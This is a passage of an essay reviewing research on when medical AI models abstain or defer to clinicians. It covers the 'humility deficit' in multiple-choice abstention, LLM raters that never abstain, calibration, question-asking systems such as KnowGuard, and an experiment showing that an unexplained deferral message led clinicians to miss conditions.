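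Removing the key fact enlarged these sets much less than adding the option to abstain did. Some of that difference may arise because a longer list of options leaves room for a larger set. But if losing an essential fact barely changes a model's probabilities, a rule that defers whenever uncertainty is high will also miss many of these cases. Asking the models to reason step by step made little difference, and turning on the Qwen models' "thinking" mode made them abstain slightly less.

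### The wording of the option

*CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) removed the correct answer instead of a fact. The replacement was "None of the above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance", and a model could avoid a wrong answer only by choosing it. The study tested 17 models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, on two sets of exam questions and on clinical cases from the JAMA journals that ask what the reader would do next.

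When the JAMA cases offered three wrong answers and one option to abstain, GPT-5.2 abstained on just over half of them if that option was "None of the above", 25% if it was "I don't know", and 20% if it was "I need assistance", the wording closest to deferral. Picking at random among the four options would give 25%. On average, the other models also chose "None of the above" most often and "I need assistance" least often.

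When the list included both "None of the above" and "I don't know", the 17 models chose "I don't know" on an average of 5% of the JAMA cases and a wrong answer on 71%. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" less than 1% of the time. Larger models were better at finding the correct answer when it was listed, but their ability to reject a list of wrong answers did not improve as much. Guo and colleagues call the gap between these two abilities the "humility deficit", and it generally widened with model size in the Gemma, Llama and Qwen 2.5 families.

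The three wordings are not quite equivalent. A doctor who has ruled out every option can truthfully tick "None of the above", but "I don't know" would be false. And when the question is what to do next, the best remaining option may be a reasonable second choice. Even with the wording that produced its best results, GPT-5.2 picked a wrong answer in nearly half of the cases. A hospital that relies on a model to abstain would have to test the exact wording it plans to use.

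### Models that grade other models

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) studied abstention in a different task. Five language models answered 3,800 questions from German medical students' flashcards. Ten physicians and nine models then rated the answers as correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to judge. All the raters could see the flashcard's own answer.

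Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two models that agreed most closely with the physicians' majority view, each rated 19,000 answers and never abstained. The physicians' median abstention rate rose from 2.7% on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest.

Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini never abstained, though both gave doubtful ratings they could have withheld. On the 200 questions that all ten physicians rated, Gemini disagreed with the majority on about 12% of answers and GPT-5.4 Mini on about 16%. The average physician disagreed with the other nine almost as often as Gemini did. The two smallest models abstained most, on 4% and 6% of answers, but one of them abstained slightly less on hard questions than on easy ones, so its abstentions would have been little use for finding the difficult cases.

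This study tested marking rather than patient care, and the researchers used the models' lowest reasoning settings. A neurologist may also have better reason than a general-purpose model to say that a question about skin disease is outside her field.

### Probabilities and questions

A hospital could avoid the problem of wording by reading a model's probabilities and applying a threshold such as Chow's. But a language model's probabilities are for the next piece of text, not the diagnosis. In *OmniMed-Jev*, Tang and Chen (2026) instead trained a medical image model to give a probability for every option on a list. Its probabilities matched the observed frequencies far better than those of a text-producing version in three of four kinds of task, with similar accuracy. The two versions also differed in how much they learned from each image, so the new format may not explain all of the improvement.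 Better calibration also can't supply information that the model never received.

A model can prompt the user for that fact. The British Nationality Act program could do so easily, because each of its rules listed the facts it needed. A language model has no such list. In *KnowGuard*, Dang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a partial substitute by turning more than 300 World Health Organization guidelines into a network of about 22,000 medical terms and over 100,000 links between them.

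KnowGuard begins with only the patient's age, sex and main complaint. In each round it searches the network for links relevant to what the patient has said, ranks them, and passes the best to GPT-4, which either asks another question or gives a diagnosis. In one example, a patient has abdominal pain, and the network links a class of HIV drugs to inflammation of the pancreas, which gives GPT-4 a reason to ask about the patient's medication.

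Dang and colleagues compared this with GPT-4 deciding for itself in each round whether it was ready to answer. Averaged over three collections of cases, KnowGuard was right 73.1% of the time, compared with 69.2% when GPT-4 decided for itself, and needed 5.7 rounds of conversation instead of 13.0. Its accuracy was higher by 8.7 percentage points on questions from African medical schools and exams, but by only 1.2 on American licensing questions.

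The patients in this test were also language models. Each had a complete record and answered truthfully, while real patients forget what they take or, like the woman who fears her son, have reasons to withhold information. Another model marked the diagnoses. When a case came from a multiple-choice question, that model matched each diagnosis to the closest option, so a vague answer could be marked correct. The result is good evidence that guidelines help a model choose its questions, but it doesn't show how many facts real patients would reveal in response.

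### When the model leaves the doctor to decide

Researchers who simulate deferral usually use decisions that people made without AI, assuming that people would decide the same way after a model abstained. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* with 259 clinicians in nine American states. About three-quarters were physicians, and most of the others were physician assistants or nurse practitioners.

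The clinicians read cases based on 45 patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't supply enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. Common causes include pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient can have any combination of these or none. Each case included the patient's history, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians rated the likelihood of each condition from 0 to 100 and chose among antibiotics, diuretics and steroids, the standard treatments for these conditions. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's full record to determine which conditions the patient actually had.

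All the clinicians began with three cases without AI. In the next six, 125 clinicians saw all of a model's predictions. The other 134 saw the same predictions except for 28 on which the model was mostly wrong. In place of those, they saw the message "the model defers to you". The researchers picked these 28 of the 135 predictions by hand because they wanted to study people's reactions, not the quality of a method for deferring. The table covers only the diagnoses and treatments in these 28 predictions.

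| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Conditions present but missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Conditions absent but diagnosed | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% | 53% | 58% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 38% | 53% | 40% |

Wrong predictions made the clinicians clearly worse, mainly by leading them to diagnose conditions that patients didn't have. Withholding the predictions brought diagnostic accuracy almost back to where it started, but clinicians then missed 18% more of the conditions that were present than they did without AI (46% against 39%), and 35% more of the treatments that patients needed. Only the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant.

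After a deferral, clinicians behaved as if they wanted stronger evidence before diagnosing a condition. Suppose a model defers on 1,000 possible diagnoses, of which 300 are present. At the rates in the table, clinicians without AI would miss 117 and wrongly diagnose 189. After a deferral, they would miss 138 and wrongly diagnose 147. That is 21 fewer mistakes, but the result is worse for patients if a missed condition is more than twice as bad as a wrong diagnosis. In the treatment decisions, missed treatments rose and unneeded ones did not fall.

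The AI affected physician assistants and nurse practitioners, who had less extensive training, more than it affected physicians. Their accuracy fell from 72% to 51% when they saw wrong predictions, and was 66% when the model withheld them. Physicians' accuracy fell from 65% to 59% when they saw wrong predictions, and was 63% when the model withheld them. The study was too small to test these differences.

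### Does silence reassure?

One likely explanation is that clinicians took a missing score as a sign that the condition was absent. If a screen shows a score of 85 for heart failure and none for pneumonia, a doctor may think that a serious pneumonia would have shown up. This would fit both the rise in missed conditions and the fall in false diagnoses.

The clinicians had been told otherwise. Before they could continue, those in the deferral group had to choose the correct meaning of the message, which was that the model might or might not have predicted that the patient had the condition. But people can be swayed by a message even when they know what it means.

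Jabbour and colleagues offer two other explanations. The conditions with scores may have come to mind more easily, so that the doctor who saw 85 for heart failure stopped looking for a second cause. Or the message may have made the case seem harder and led clinicians to deliberate more, which some research links to diagnostic errors. The clinicians rated these cases as slightly harder, at 1.27 on a four-point scale against 1.17 without AI. But if difficulty were the only cause, we would expect more false diagnoses as well as more missed ones.

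An experiment could separate the first two explanations by withholding all three predictions for some patients. The lack of predictions could still reassure doctors, but no other condition would stand out. In an earlier experiment, Bondi and colleagues withheld predictions completely for some photographs that might contain wild animals, and found that this reduced the harm from a bad model. Their participants were not doctors deciding between several diseases, so the comparison is only suggestive.

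Another problem is that the cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or a change of pace could have affected the later ones. Only the two groups with AI were assigned at random, and they missed conditions about equally often (44% and 46%). Random assignment most directly supports the finding that hiding wrong predictions halved false diagnoses. The claim that deferral is worse than no AI depends on the weaker comparison with the first three cases. A third group that read all nine cases without AI would have made that claim much firmer.

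Written cases also differ from hospital work. The clinicians spent about 20 minutes on nine patients whom they could not question or examine, and nobody would suffer if they were wrong. On a ward, a doctor who omits antibiotics in the morning can add them in the evening if the patient gets a fever. She may also be interrupted, and have more reason to welcome a screen that seems to reduce her work. The study gives good reason to doubt that doctors ignore an abstention, but its percentages may not apply to the care of real patients.

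### Saying more than "the model defers to you"

The obvious remedy is to give a reason in the message. "The model gave no estimate for pneumonia because the X-ray is too blurred. Pneumonia has not been ruled out" would be harder to take as good news.

Software can reliably state why it abstained when the cause was a simple check, such as one for a blank field or an unapproved camera. A reason that a language model writes may not be the real one, as Posner warned about legal explanations. Jabbour and colleagues tested only a message that gave no reason, and they note that explanations of ordinary predictions have had mixed results and can lead people to trust a faulty model. Strong and colleagues showed people reasons with deferred reports of spinal scans, but these concerned the patient's disorder, not why the model had deferred.

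A request for missing information goes further, because it gives the doctor something to do. A doctor is unlikely to mistake a question such as "Does she take a blood thinner?" for reassurance. KnowGuard shows that such requests can improve a model's diagnoses in simulation. Its test did not involve doctors, so it doesn't show whether they would think for themselves after answering the question or wait for the model's diagnosis.

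*How to create "humble" AI*, published by MIT News in March 2026, describes a framework from an MIT-led group that combines several of these ideas. One component, the Epistemic Virtue Score, checks whether a model's confidence exceeds what the evidence supports. If it does, the system flags the mismatch, then asks for specific tests or patient history or recommends a specialist. Leo Anthony Celi, the physician who leads the work, wants AI to act as a coach and not an oracle. The article reports that his team is building the framework into systems based on records from a Boston hospital and introducing it to clinicians there, but it gives no results. The score will have to respond to missing evidence better than the models in Machcha's study did, since their uncertainty hardly changed when an essential fact was removed.

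Jabbour and colleagues suggest more training to remind clinicians to consider conditions for which a model gives no prediction. A trial could compare this with the other remedies by randomly assigning clinicians to work without AI or with a model that defers without explanation, gives a reason for deferring, or requests more information. It would need to count missed and false diagnoses separately. It should also count extra tests, because a system that requests a scan whenever it is uncertain may catch more disease only by making patients wait longer.
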